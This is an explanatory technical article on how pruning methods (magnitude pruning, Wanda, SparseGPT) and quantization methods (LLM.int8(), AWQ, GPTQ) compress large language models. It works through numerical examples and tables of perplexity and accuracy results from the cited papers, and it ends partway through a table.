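# Pruning and quantizing large language models: how magnitude pruning, Wanda, LLM.int8() and AWQ work, and how their effects on model behaviour are measured

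## What do pruning and quantization change in a language model?

Pruning and quantization make a trained neural network smaller. Pruning sets some of the network's stored numbers to zero, while quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Engineers apply both to large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, mainly because these models need so much memory. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion stored numbers. At 16 bits each, they fill 350 gigabytes, and Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *AWQ* that even NVIDIA's B200 graphics processor (GPU) holds only 192 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, the same numbers would fill about 88 gigabytes.

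A compressed model does not produce exactly the same outputs as the original, uncompressed model, which usually uses 16-bit precision. The size of the difference varies between builds, which are compressed copies made with a particular method, settings and software. Developers of compression methods have mostly judged their builds by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Perplexity* that this is too narrow, because a build can keep its perplexity and still do worse on practical tasks, and because perplexity does not measure bias, toxicity or truthfulness.

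### Weights and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a long stack of layers, and at the end the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most of the arithmetic happens in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W and may add a fixed vector b:

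y = Wx + b

The matrix has one row for each output and one column for each input. Non-linear functions sit between the linear layers because without them the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear layer, as Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*.

The entries of W are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever the input text. The numbers in x and y are activations, which the model computes again for every token. Suppose a toy layer has two inputs, two outputs and no b, and the rows of W are (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). For the input (10, 1), the outputs are 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8 and 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A file on disk has to store the four weights, but not the activations 10, 1, 4.8 and 1.8, which exist only while the model runs.

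Real layers have thousands of rows and columns. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the pruning method Wanda, reports that linear layers hold around 99% of all parameters. Sun, Liu and colleagues left alone only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the final layer, which scores the next token. Compressing a language model therefore consists almost entirely of replacing each matrix W with a matrix W′ that needs less memory or computation.

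### Pruning and sparsity patterns

Pruning sets some of the weights in a matrix to zero, and the share it sets to zero is called sparsity. A zero weight contributes nothing to the output, so in principle the hardware can skip the multiplication and the file can omit the number. Whether either saving is achieved in practice depends on where the zeros are in the matrix.

Unstructured sparsity allows zeros anywhere in a weight matrix, so a pruning method can remove whichever weights matter least. This usually loses the least accuracy. However, the software must record the position of every surviving weight, and GPUs, which are fast at regular blocks of arithmetic, handle scattered numbers badly. Tasou and colleagues describe the speed of such computations as potentially "disappointingly low". If the pruned matrix stays in the ordinary dense format, zeros included, it takes as much memory as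 before.

The 2:4 pattern is a compromise in which two of every four consecutive weights in a row must be zero. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes the circuits NVIDIA built for it. The format stores the two remaining values in each group and uses 2 bits to record the position of each. Four 16-bit weights then take 36 bits instead of 64, a saving of about 44%, and the GPU can do the multiplications up to twice as fast. According to *Samoyeds* (2025), a paper on running sparse models on such circuits, AMD has built similar ones into its MI300 series, and the programming framework PyTorch supports the pattern. The fixed pattern reduces accuracy because it restricts which weights can be kept. In the group 0.9, 0.6, −0.7, 0.1, for example, the rule removes the 0.6 even if the four weights in the neighbouring group are all close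 to zero. The looser 4:8 pattern requires four zeros in every eight weights.

Structured pruning removes whole rows, neurons or layers. This leaves a smaller dense network that runs well on any hardware, but the accuracy loss is often severe. He, Yin and colleagues (2025) left it out of their experiments in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* for that reason. The pruning methods below all remove individual weights.

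### Quantization as rounding

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values that span the range of the weights, and stores that value's position in the set as a small integer. A separate number, the scale, records the spacing between these values. An 8-bit integer can represent 256 values and a 4-bit integer 16, compared with tens of thousands for a 16-bit number.

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common method for quantizing a set of numbers to 8 bits. The method divides 127 by the largest absolute value in the set, multiplies every number by the result, and rounds to the nearest integer. For example, if the weights are 0.504, −0.318, 0.127 and 1.27, the multiplier is 127 / 1.27 = 100. The products are 50.4, −31.8, 12.7 and 127, which round to 50, −32, 13 and 127. To use the weights again, the software divides these integers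 by 100 and gets 0.50, −0.32, 0.13 and 1.27. The recovered values are 0.01 apart at their closest possible spacing, so rounding changes each weight by at most half of that, or 0.005.

With 4 bits and a grid running from −7 to 7, the step widens to about 0.18, and the same four weights become roughly 0.54, −0.36, 0.18 and 1.27. The third weight, originally 0.127, has grown by more than 40%. This procedure, called round-to-nearest, only moves each number to the closest grid value. It is the baseline that more elaborate methods try to beat.

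A single large value reduces the precision of all the weights quantized with it. If the last weight in the example were 12.7 rather than 1.27, the 8-bit multiplier would fall to 10, and the other three would come back as 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. The usual remedy is to give each small group of neighbouring weights its own scale, so that a large value affects only its own group. The number of weights that share a scale is called the group size, and 128 is a common choice. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) estimate in *GPTQ* that the additional scales add about 0.15 bits per weight at that size.

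Methods also differ in whether they quantize the activations. Weight-only methods such as AWQ and GPTQ store the weights in 3 or 4 bits and convert them back to 16 bits just before each multiplication. This saves memory, and it saves time mainly because the GPU has less data to fetch. LLM.int8() rounds both weights and activations, and multiplies most of them as 8-bit integers. Activations are harder to quantize well because language models have outlier features, which are activation dimensions with values far larger than the rest. These values stretch the grid as the 12.7 did.

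### Keeping a layer's output close to the original

The purpose of keeping weight changes small is to preserve the layer's output, which the next layer receives. The same change in a weight can affect that output a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the activation that multiplies it.

For example, suppose a pruning method must remove one weight from the second row of the toy layer, (0.1, 0.8). For the input (10, 1), the 0.1 contributes 1.0 to the output of 1.8 and the 0.8 contributes 0.8, so removing the 0.8 changes the output less, even though it is the larger weight. A method may also adjust the remaining weight. Raising the 0.1 to 0.18 restores the output to 1.8 for this input.

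Several compression methods turn this idea into an explicit objective. They run a small text sample, the calibration set, through the model and collect the vectors that arrive at a given layer as the columns of a matrix X. They then look for a compressed matrix W′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖WX − W′X‖²

This is the layer output error. WX holds the original outputs for all the sample inputs, and W′X holds the compressed ones. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of their difference. Frantar and colleagues use the formula for quantization, where every entry of W′ must lie on the grid. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, use it for pruning, where a set share of the entries must be zero. Lin and colleagues minimise the same difference but search only over ways of rescaling the weights before rounding. Wanda does not solve this minimisation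 problem directly, but its scoring rule approximates it with little computation.

Without X in the formula, the best W′ would depend only on the weights. The best pruning method would be to zero the smallest weights, which is magnitude pruning, and the best quantization method on a fixed grid would be round-to-nearest. The calibrated methods also use X to account for which input dimensions have large values and which tend to vary together. Since WX − W′X equals (W − W′)X, the sample text affects the error only through XXᵀ, which is the same for every row of the layer. SparseGPT and GPTQ use this to share most of their computation between rows.

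Even so, no efficient general method is known for solving the pruning problem exactly, because jointly choosing which weights to remove and what values to give the others is NP-hard. Frantar and Alistarh therefore use an approximation. They also compress each layer separately and then combine the results. SparseGPT, GPTQ and Wanda all work from the first layer to the last and feed later layers the outputs of those already compressed, so that X reflects the inputs each layer will receive in the compressed model.

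The objective covers only the inputs in X. In the toy layer, the adjusted row (0.18, 0) reproduces the output exactly for the input (10, 1), but for (1, 10) it gives 0.18 where the original row gives 8.1. Real calibration sets guard against this by including many inputs. The usual set, used in the GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda papers, has 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages, which provides about 262,000 input vectors per layer. This is still a tiny sample of what users may type, and which text to choose is itself a research question.

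### Compression without retraining

Pruning is older than large language models, and earlier methods retrained the network after removing weights. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, removed all weights below a threshold and then retrained the network so that the remaining weights could compensate. They cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of the weights before accuracy fell. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training. Mishra and colleagues likewise repeat the entire training session after imposing the 2:4 pattern. The counterpart for quantization is quantization-aware training, which lets the network adapt to the rounding during training.

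Few users of a large language model have the compute to retrain it. Frantar and colleagues estimate that training a 175-billion-parameter model takes tens to hundreds of GPU-years, whereas GPTQ quantizes one in about four GPU-hours. Post-training methods therefore compress the finished model without retraining it. Some of them alter the surviving weights, but they calculate the new values layer by layer from the output error and never train the model on a task. Researchers now apply magnitude pruning to language models without the retraining that Han and colleagues considered critical, which may partly explain its poor results.

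Developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests after the models have learned to predict ordinary text. They fine-tune the model on example conversations, some of which show an assistant declining, and then commonly train it further on human or automated ratings in which a refusal scores higher than a harmful answer. This training changes the same weight matrices that a compression method later prunes or rounds, and the layer output error has no term for whether the model still refuses.

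### Six methods compared

Xu and colleagues' overview of the main methods mostly agrees with the papers that introduced them, except on AWQ. Xu and colleagues write that AWQ keeps some important weights in 16 bits. Lin and colleagues tested this and found that it worked, but rejected it because hardware handles mixed formats poorly. The final method scales up the weights of important input channels before rounding, then stores all of the layer's weights in few bits. Xu and colleagues also write that AWQ updates weights, which is true only in that it rescales them. Unlike GPTQ, it does not adjust one weight to compensate for the error in another. They also describe SparseGPT as choosing which weights to remove based on the weight alone, but Frantar and Alistarh's formula includes a term computed from the calibration inputs as well.

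Xu and colleagues count both 50% sparsity and 8-bit storage as 50% compression, and 4-bit storage as 75%, but the actual savings are somewhat smaller. Removing half of a model's 16-bit weights saves about 44%, because the file must also record the positions of the remaining weights. For 8-bit storage, Dettmers and colleagues measured a 1.96-fold reduction, or about 49%, in the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM.

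| Method | What is changed | Calibration text needed? | Surviving weights adjusted? | Usual compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Smallest weights become zero | No | No, unless retraining follows | 50% sparsity, unstructured or 2:4 |
| Wanda | Weights with the lowest product of size and input activation become zero | Yes, 128 sequences | No | 50% sparsity, unstructured, 4:8 or 2:4 |
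| SparseGPT | Weights whose removal adds least to the output error become zero | Yes, 128 sequences | Yes | 50–60% unstructured sparsity, or 4:8 or 2:4 |
| LLM.int8() | Weights and activations go to 8 bits; outlier features stay in 16 | No | No, only rounded | 8 bits, about half the memory |
| AWQ | Weights go to 3 or 4 bits | Yes, a small sample | Rescaled by input channel before rounding | 4 bits, about a quarter of the memory |
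| GPTQ | Weights go to 3 or 4 bits | Yes, 128 sequences | Yes, those not yet rounded | 4 bits, about a quarter of the memory |

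## How do magnitude pruning and Wanda choose which weights to remove?

In each layer, magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Some language models still work after pruning with Wanda but not after magnitude pruning. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, magnitude pruning raised its perplexity from 10 to at least 10,000, while Wanda raised it to 11.4.

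### Magnitude pruning

Han and colleagues set the pruning threshold for each layer as a multiple of the standard deviation of its weights, with lower thresholds for layers where pruning did more damage. They also pruned and retrained several times, which let them cut the number of weights in AlexNet ninefold, rather than fivefold, without losing accuracy.

Without retraining, magnitude pruning does badly on many large language models. Frantar and Alistarh could remove only about 10% of the weights of OPT-175B, and about 30% of those of BLOOM-176B, another large open model from 2022, before accuracy dropped significantly. With half its weights removed, OPT-175B's average score on five language tasks fell from 70.3% to 31.1%, close to the score expected from guessing.

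Magnitude pruning did far less damage than random pruning to the three models that *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested at 50% sparsity. The original Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini had perplexities of 8.9, 4.4 and 4.4. These rose to 54.1, 6.3 and 37.5 with magnitude pruning, to 13.1, 4.5 and 5.7 with Wanda, and to between about 98,000 and 48 million with random pruning. A weight's size is therefore a useful guide to its importance, though magnitude pruning still left two of the three models unusable. These results contradict the claim in *SparseSwaps* (Zimmer, Roux and colleagues, 2025) that magnitude pruning is no better than random pruning for large language models.

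### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

The objection to ranking weights by size is much older than language models. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed ranking weights by saliency, which is the amount by which the training error rises when a weight disappears. Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the error again would take far too long, so they estimated the rise from the derivatives of the error E:

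ΔE ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (the last sum over pairs with i ≠ j)

Here δᵢ is the change in weight i, gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and the numbers hᵢⱼ are second derivatives, which together form the Hessian matrix H. In a fully trained network the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, which describes how weights interact. Deleting weight k means changing it by −wₖ, and the estimated cost is then

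sₖ = ½ hₖₖwₖ²

By this formula, a small weight can matter more than a large one if the error curves steeply as that weight changes. In a 2,578-parameter network that read handwritten digits, deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the error significantly less than deleting the smallest weights. The predicted rise matched the actual one for roughly the first 800 deletions, then diverged from it, partly because the interactions between weights that the formula neglects had become important.

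Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also lets the remaining weights change to make up for the one that disappears. If weight q goes, the best change to the weights and the resulting rise in error are

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Hassibi and Stork compared magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one trained network, the first two methods each removed a weight whose loss could not be repaired by retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed the correct weight from every network they tried. In terms of the Hessian, magnitude pruning amounts to assuming that the error curves equally in every direction, and Optimal Brain Damage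 amounts to assuming that weights do not interact. Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions in every problem they examined.

The obstacle is the size of H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. That is about 6.5 million entries for Le Cun and colleagues' small network and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion weights.

SparseGPT and Wanda avoid this by using the error in each layer's output instead of the whole network's training error. For a single row of weights, that error is exactly quadratic, and its Hessian is XXᵀ (up to a factor of 2, which cancels). This matrix has one entry per pair of inputs, or about 17 million for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Sun and colleagues therefore describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage with a local objective. SparseGPT similarly revives Optimal Brain Surgeon.

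### Wanda's score

Wanda gives the weight that connects input j to output i the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

The input norm ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all tokens in the calibration set. Sun and colleagues tried other measures of an input's size, such as the sum of its absolute values or its maximum, but this norm tended to work better.

Wanda was motivated by the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues had described. Their values are about 100 times larger than typical ones, so even a very small weight on such an input can matter. But outlier features probably don't fully explain why magnitude pruning fails. Sun and colleagues say these features emerge at around 6 billion parameters, yet magnitude pruning also ruined BLOOM-560M, which has about a tenth as many. Much smaller differences in input scale can also reverse a ranking based on weight size.

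Consider one output with four weights, to prune to 50% sparsity:

| Weight | Input norm | Wanda score | Score squared | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 4.0 | 16.00 | removes | keeps |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | keeps | removes |
| −0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | removes | keeps |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | keeps | removes |

If the four inputs are uncorrelated over the calibration text, the squared output error is the sum of the squared scores of the removed weights. This is 16 + 2.25 = 18.25 for magnitude pruning and 1.44 + 0.25 = 1.69 for Wanda. The squared scores of all four weights add up to 19.94, so the error is about 92% of the output's total squared size for magnitude pruning and about 8% for Wanda. Nearly all of the difference comes from the weight of 0.1, which is the smallest of the four but has by far the largest input.

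Wanda compares scores only among weights in the same row of the matrix, which all feed the same output. At 50% sparsity, it removes exactly half of the weights feeding each output. For 2:4 sparsity, it compares scores within each group of four consecutive weights in a row and removes the two weights with the lowest scores, so the result in the example would be the same.

Wanda runs the calibration text through the model once and doesn't compute gradients or invert matrices. Sun and colleagues computed its scores for LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, in 0.54 seconds on NVIDIA A6000 GPUs, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT's scores.

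### SparseGPT and correlated inputs

SparseGPT applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas to the layer output error. Its score is

Wᵢⱼ² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

and after removing a weight it adjusts others in the same row to compensate. In practice the software adds a small constant to the diagonal of XXᵀ so that the inverse exists.

In the example, suppose that the inputs of the weights 0.6 and −0.3 have a correlation of 0.8 and that the other inputs remain uncorrelated. The entry of XXᵀ for that pair is then 0.8 × 2 × 5 = 8. SparseGPT also removes the 0.6 and the 0.5, but because of the correlation, it can offset part of the error from removing the 0.6 by changing the −0.3 to −0.108. This reduces that error from 1.44 to 0.52, and the total error from 1.69 to 0.77.

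Wanda's score follows from SparseGPT's if the correlations are left out. With uncorrelated inputs, XXᵀ has the squared norms ‖Xⱼ‖² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/‖Xⱼ‖² on the diagonal, so SparseGPT's score becomes

Wᵢⱼ² × ‖Xⱼ‖²

This is the square of Wanda's score, which is never negative, so both scores rank the weights in the same order. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the correction also disappears, because each column of the inverse has only one non-zero entry, which belongs to the removed weight itself. Wanda therefore loses nothing by omitting the correction step in this case.

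Zimmer and colleagues derive Wanda's score in another way, from an upper bound on the output error. The error is the square of the removed weights' summed contributions, which is at most the number of removed weights times the sum of their squared contributions. Wanda minimizes this bound. When inputs are correlated, the actual error may be well below the bound, and removing a different set of weights may produce a smaller error.

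Taking correlations into account requires a lot of computation because different rows lose different weights, so each row would need its own matrix inverse. Frantar and Alistarh instead go through the columns from left to right and let only the weights to the right of a removed weight compensate for it. All rows can then use the same sequence of inverses. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the layer's width rather than the fourth power, and pruning a 175-billion-parameter model takes about four hours on one A100 GPU. The correction is weaker for weights removed near the right-hand edge, because few weights are left to adjust.

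SparseGPT also chooses which weights to remove one block of 128 columns at a time, so that each choice reflects the corrections already made. Within a block, some columns can lose more weights than others. Frantar and Alistarh considered this flexibility important for language models because the columns that receive outlier features are especially sensitive.

### The 2023 comparison

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models, without retraining. The perplexities below are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These results established Wanda as a standard baseline, though they are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

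| Model | Original | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% | Magnitude, 2:4 | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 | 42.13 | 11.00 | 11.53 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 | 18.37 | 9.11 | 9.58 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.31 | 5.24 | 9.10 | 7.16 | 6.90 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 | 7.11 | 6.28 | 6.25 |
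| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 | 54.59 | 10.17 | 11.02 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.63 | 5.56 | 8.33 | 8.32 | 8.27 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 6.33 | 5.40 | 5.16 |

At 50% unstructured sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT perform almost equally well. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B using five different samples of calibration text, both methods averaged a perplexity of 7.25. They differ more under the 2:4 pattern, where SparseGPT is better on the 7-billion-parameter models and Wanda is better on the largest ones. On the older OPT models, SparseGPT has a small but consistent lead.

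Magnitude pruning gives clearly the worst perplexity of the three methods in almost every case. The exception is LLaMA-2-13B with the 2:4 pattern, where all three perplexities are within 0.06 of each other. Despite the similar perplexities, magnitude pruning scored 49.9% on a set of seven language tasks there, compared with about 55% for the other two methods.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether adding a correction step would improve Wanda. The step helped more when pruning had done more damage. On LLaMA-7B, it did not improve perplexity at 50% sparsity (7.26 without it and 7.32 with it) and improved it modestly at 2:4 sparsity (11.53 and 10.89). At 70% sparsity it cut perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, although a model with either perplexity is of little use.

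More recent results at higher sparsity are consistent with this. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights of two newer models and measured retention, the pruned model's score divided by the original's, averaged over general knowledge, commonsense, code and mathematics. With C4 as the calibration text, SparseGPT retained 40.0% on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 50.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, and Wanda retained 34.0% and 47.6%. Magnitude pruning retained 9.5% and 14.5%.

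Wanda also preserves more of a model's internal features than magnitude pruning does. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. The study counts how many of the original model's features have a close match after pruning. At 30% sparsity, 79% of Gemma 2's features survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning. The gap was smaller in a Llama model at 50% sparsity, where 71% survived Wanda and 51% survived magnitude pruning.

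### Which weights compete with each other

Wanda differs from ordinary magnitude pruning in its score and in its rule that weights compete only within a row. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues combined each score with different comparison groups, leaving out SparseGPT's correction step. These are the perplexities for LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity:

| Score | Whole layer | Same output (row) | Same input (column) |
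|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| SparseGPT | 7.91 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

Comparing weights within each row instead of across the whole layer improves results with all three scores. With Wanda's score, it lowers perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26. Sun and colleagues found the same benefit in every OPT and BLOOM model they tried, but in two image classifiers, comparing across the whole layer worked slightly better.

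When weights are compared within each column, all three scores select the same weights, because the weights in a column share the same input and the input norm cannot affect their order. Plain magnitude pruning with this grouping reaches 8.86, which closes about 84% of the gap between ordinary magnitude pruning and Wanda without using any calibration text. This is probably because every input keeps half of its weights, so an outlier feature cannot lose nearly all of its connections just because they are small. Much of Wanda's advantage in this experiment therefore probably comes from preventing that loss.

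The row rule also shows that a layer's output error is an imperfect guide to which weights to remove. Removing the lowest Wanda scores across the whole layer minimizes the estimated error for that layer by construction, so removing the same share from every row can only match or increase it. Yet pruning by row produces a better model.

### What later methods change

Several later methods extend Wanda with information from outside the layer being pruned. *Wanda++* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds gradients computed within each decoder block, the group of layers that is repeated to form a language model. Yang and colleagues report perplexities up to 32% lower than Wanda's, and pruning a 7-billion-parameter model still takes under ten minutes.

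*F-WANDA* (2026) varies the share of weights removed from each row, using Fisher information, a gradient-based estimate of how much the model's training loss depends on each part of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, models pruned to 50% sparsity with F-WANDA scored higher than those pruned with Wanda, by 1.6 points for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.4 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Each figure comes from a single run. Pruning takes about 2.4 times as long as with Wanda, and there is no gain for the 2:4 pattern, which fixes the share of weights removed from each row.

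Other methods adjust the weights' importance before pruning. According to *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026), RIA normalises importance by channel so that channels with large values do not dominate the ranking. DenoiseRotator rotates the weight matrices, which redistributes importance among the weights.

Other methods account for the interactions that Wanda ignores. Zimmer and colleagues' SparseSwaps starts from Wanda's selection and repeatedly swaps a removed weight for a kept one in the same row whenever the swap lowers the true output error. In the worked example, suppose the inputs of the 0.6 and the −0.3 were perfectly correlated. Their contributions, 1.2 and −1.5, would nearly cancel, so removing both would give an error of only (1.2 − 1.5)² = 0.09, compared with 1.69 for Wanda's choice. SparseSwaps would find this better pair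 by restoring the 0.5 and removing the −0.3. It can evaluate each possible swap with a few lookups because XXᵀ contains the necessary correlations.

SparseSwaps cuts the output error of individual layers by up to 60% compared with Wanda. It improves perplexity and accuracy when pruning has done substantial damage, but Zimmer and colleagues found that when the damage was small, even large cuts in layer error did not necessarily improve perplexity. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025) reports the same problem with a different search method, which first allows weights to be partly removed and then makes a final selection. This search tended to remove weights that were important to the model as a whole, and it produced better models only after the researchers protected some of the weights with the highest initial scores.

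*QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) extends the idea across two matrices in a language model's attention mechanism, one that produces queries and one that produces keys. The products of queries and keys determine how strongly each token draws on the others, so QK-Wanda scores the weights of both matrices by their effect on these products. In tests on 15 models, with only these matrices pruned to 50% sparsity, it reduced the error in the products by 60% on average. The benefit to the finished model varied. In one of the better cases, LLaMA-2-70B with 80% of these weights removed, WikiText perplexity was 20% lower and average task accuracy was 5.9 points higher than with Wanda.

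These results come from the papers that introduced each method and cover different models and sparsities, so they do not establish a ranking. They all show that lower layer error is an unreliable sign of a better model, which limits how much a better choice of weights can achieve on its own.

*OPTIMA* (2025) instead takes another method's selection of weights to remove and solves for new values of the weights that remain. With the 2:4 pattern, this raised average accuracy in 17 of 19 combinations of model and selection method, though by only 0.56 points on average. For some combinations, perplexity and accuracy moved in opposite directions.

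In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) train the surviving weights one block at a time, so that the output of each block, which contains several matrices, matches the original model's. On LLaMA-3-8B at 50% sparsity, this reduced the Wanda-pruned model's perplexity from 9.14 to 7.68 in 1.4 hours on a single GPU. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the 2:4 pattern, perplexity fell from 16.01 to 8.93. Fine-tuning the whole pruned model with small added matrices gave almost the same quality but used 64 times as much text. Adjusting each matrix separately usually did worse than adjusting a whole block, because small errors in the individual matrices accumulated as activations passed through the model.

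Once Wagner and colleagues had adjusted the remaining weights in this way, it mattered less how they had chosen them. The gap between elaborate and simple selection methods narrowed as models grew, and magnitude pruning largely stopped failing. They suggest that methods such as Wanda seem better partly because they compensate for the missing adjustment step. The choice of weights still matters a great deal for someone who wants a pruned model within minutes, but someone with a few hours of GPU time is likely to gain more from adjusting the remaining weights than from using a better selection score.

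## How does LLM.int8() run a model in 8 bits?

LLM.int8() stores the weights of a model's linear layers as 8-bit integers and does almost all of those layers' arithmetic on 8-bit integers too. It multiplies the large values of outlier features in 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues found that models of up to 175 billion parameters kept their accuracy when run this way, in about half the memory. When the outlier features were also multiplied in 8 bits, the largest of those models did no better than guessing.

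### Multiplying 8-bit integers

LLM.int8() rounds activations the same way as weights, after multiplying them by 127 divided by their largest absolute value. For example, if an output has inputs 0.3, −0.8 and 1.1 with weights 0.5, −0.3 and −0.4, its exact value is 0.15 + 0.24 − 0.44 = −0.05.

The multiplier for the activations is 127 / 1.1 ≈ 115.5, so they become 35, −92 and 127. The multiplier for the weights is 127 / 0.5 = 254, so they become 127, −76 and −102. The GPU multiplies the integers in pairs and adds the products: 4,445 + 6,992 − 12,954 = −1,517. Dividing this total by both multipliers gives about −0.052 in the original units. A single product can be as large as 127 × 127 = 16,129, so the GPU keeps the running total as a 32-bit integer.

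The simplest version of this scheme uses one multiplier for all the activations entering a layer and one for all its weights. A single large value then costs every other number precision. LLM.int8() uses many multipliers instead. Dettmers and colleagues arrange the activations as a matrix X with one row per token, and the weights as a matrix W with one column per output (the transpose of the W in y = Wx). Each row of X and each column of W has its own multiplier:

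aᵢ = 127 / maxₖ |Xᵢₖ|

bⱼ = 127 / maxₖ |Wₖⱼ|

If X̂ and Ŵ are the rounded integers, output j for token i is

Yᵢⱼ ≈ (Σₖ X̂ᵢₖŴₖⱼ) / (aᵢbⱼ)

With this vector-wise quantization, a large weight reduces precision for only one output, and a large activation for only one token.

### What a single outlier does

Suppose the token in the example has a fourth activation, 60, with a weight of 0.02. The exact output is now 1.15. The activation multiplier falls to 127 / 60 ≈ 2.1, and the four activations become 1, −2, 2 and 127. Converted back, these are about 0.47, −0.94, 0.94 and 60. The outlier is unchanged, but 0.3 has grown by more than half, and −0.8 and 1.1 now have the same magnitude. The computed output is 1.32, which is 15% too high.

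*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the outliers in large models leave only two or three of the 256 levels for an ordinary dimension. Giving each token its own multiplier does not help, because the outliers occur in the same dimensions for almost every token and so appear in nearly every row of X.

Using a separate multiplier for each input dimension would solve the problem. When Xiao and colleagues simulated this on OPT-66B, average accuracy on four language tasks was 69.4%, compared with 69.5% for the original model and 32.9% with one multiplier per token. But GPUs cannot do this efficiently, because the sum over k adds terms from different input dimensions. Each term would need its own conversion before the addition, which would interrupt the fast integer arithmetic.

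### The split between 16 and 8 bits

LLM.int8() therefore takes the outlier dimensions out of the integer multiplication. In each linear layer, it does the following:

1. It searches the 16-bit input X for columns in which at least one token has a value larger than 6 in either direction.
2. It multiplies those columns by the matching rows of W in 16 bits.
3. It rounds the remaining columns of X to 8 bits, with one multiplier per token, and multiplies them by the 8-bit weights. It then converts the 32-bit totals back to 16 bits.
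4. It adds the two results.

In the example, the first product is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2. The other three activations can again use a multiplier of 115.5, which reproduces them as 0.303, −0.797 and 1.1. They contribute −0.052 to the output, so the total is 1.148, compared with the exact 1.15.

Dettmers and colleagues chose the threshold of 6 by experiment, because perplexity stopped getting worse when every dimension above it was kept in 16 bits. Values in ordinary dimensions usually lie between −3.5 and 3.5. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, no more than seven dimensions counted as outliers, so more than 99.9% of the values still went through the 8-bit multiplication. The split used only about 0.1% more memory.

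This procedure needs no calibration text because the weight multipliers depend only on the weights, and the software finds the activation multipliers and outlier columns for each input while the model runs. A user can therefore load a 16-bit model, convert it and start using it immediately. The disadvantage is that every layer has to do this extra work for every input.

### Accuracy and speed

Dettmers and colleagues first compared 8-bit methods on a family of models from Meta, using perplexity on C4:

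| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
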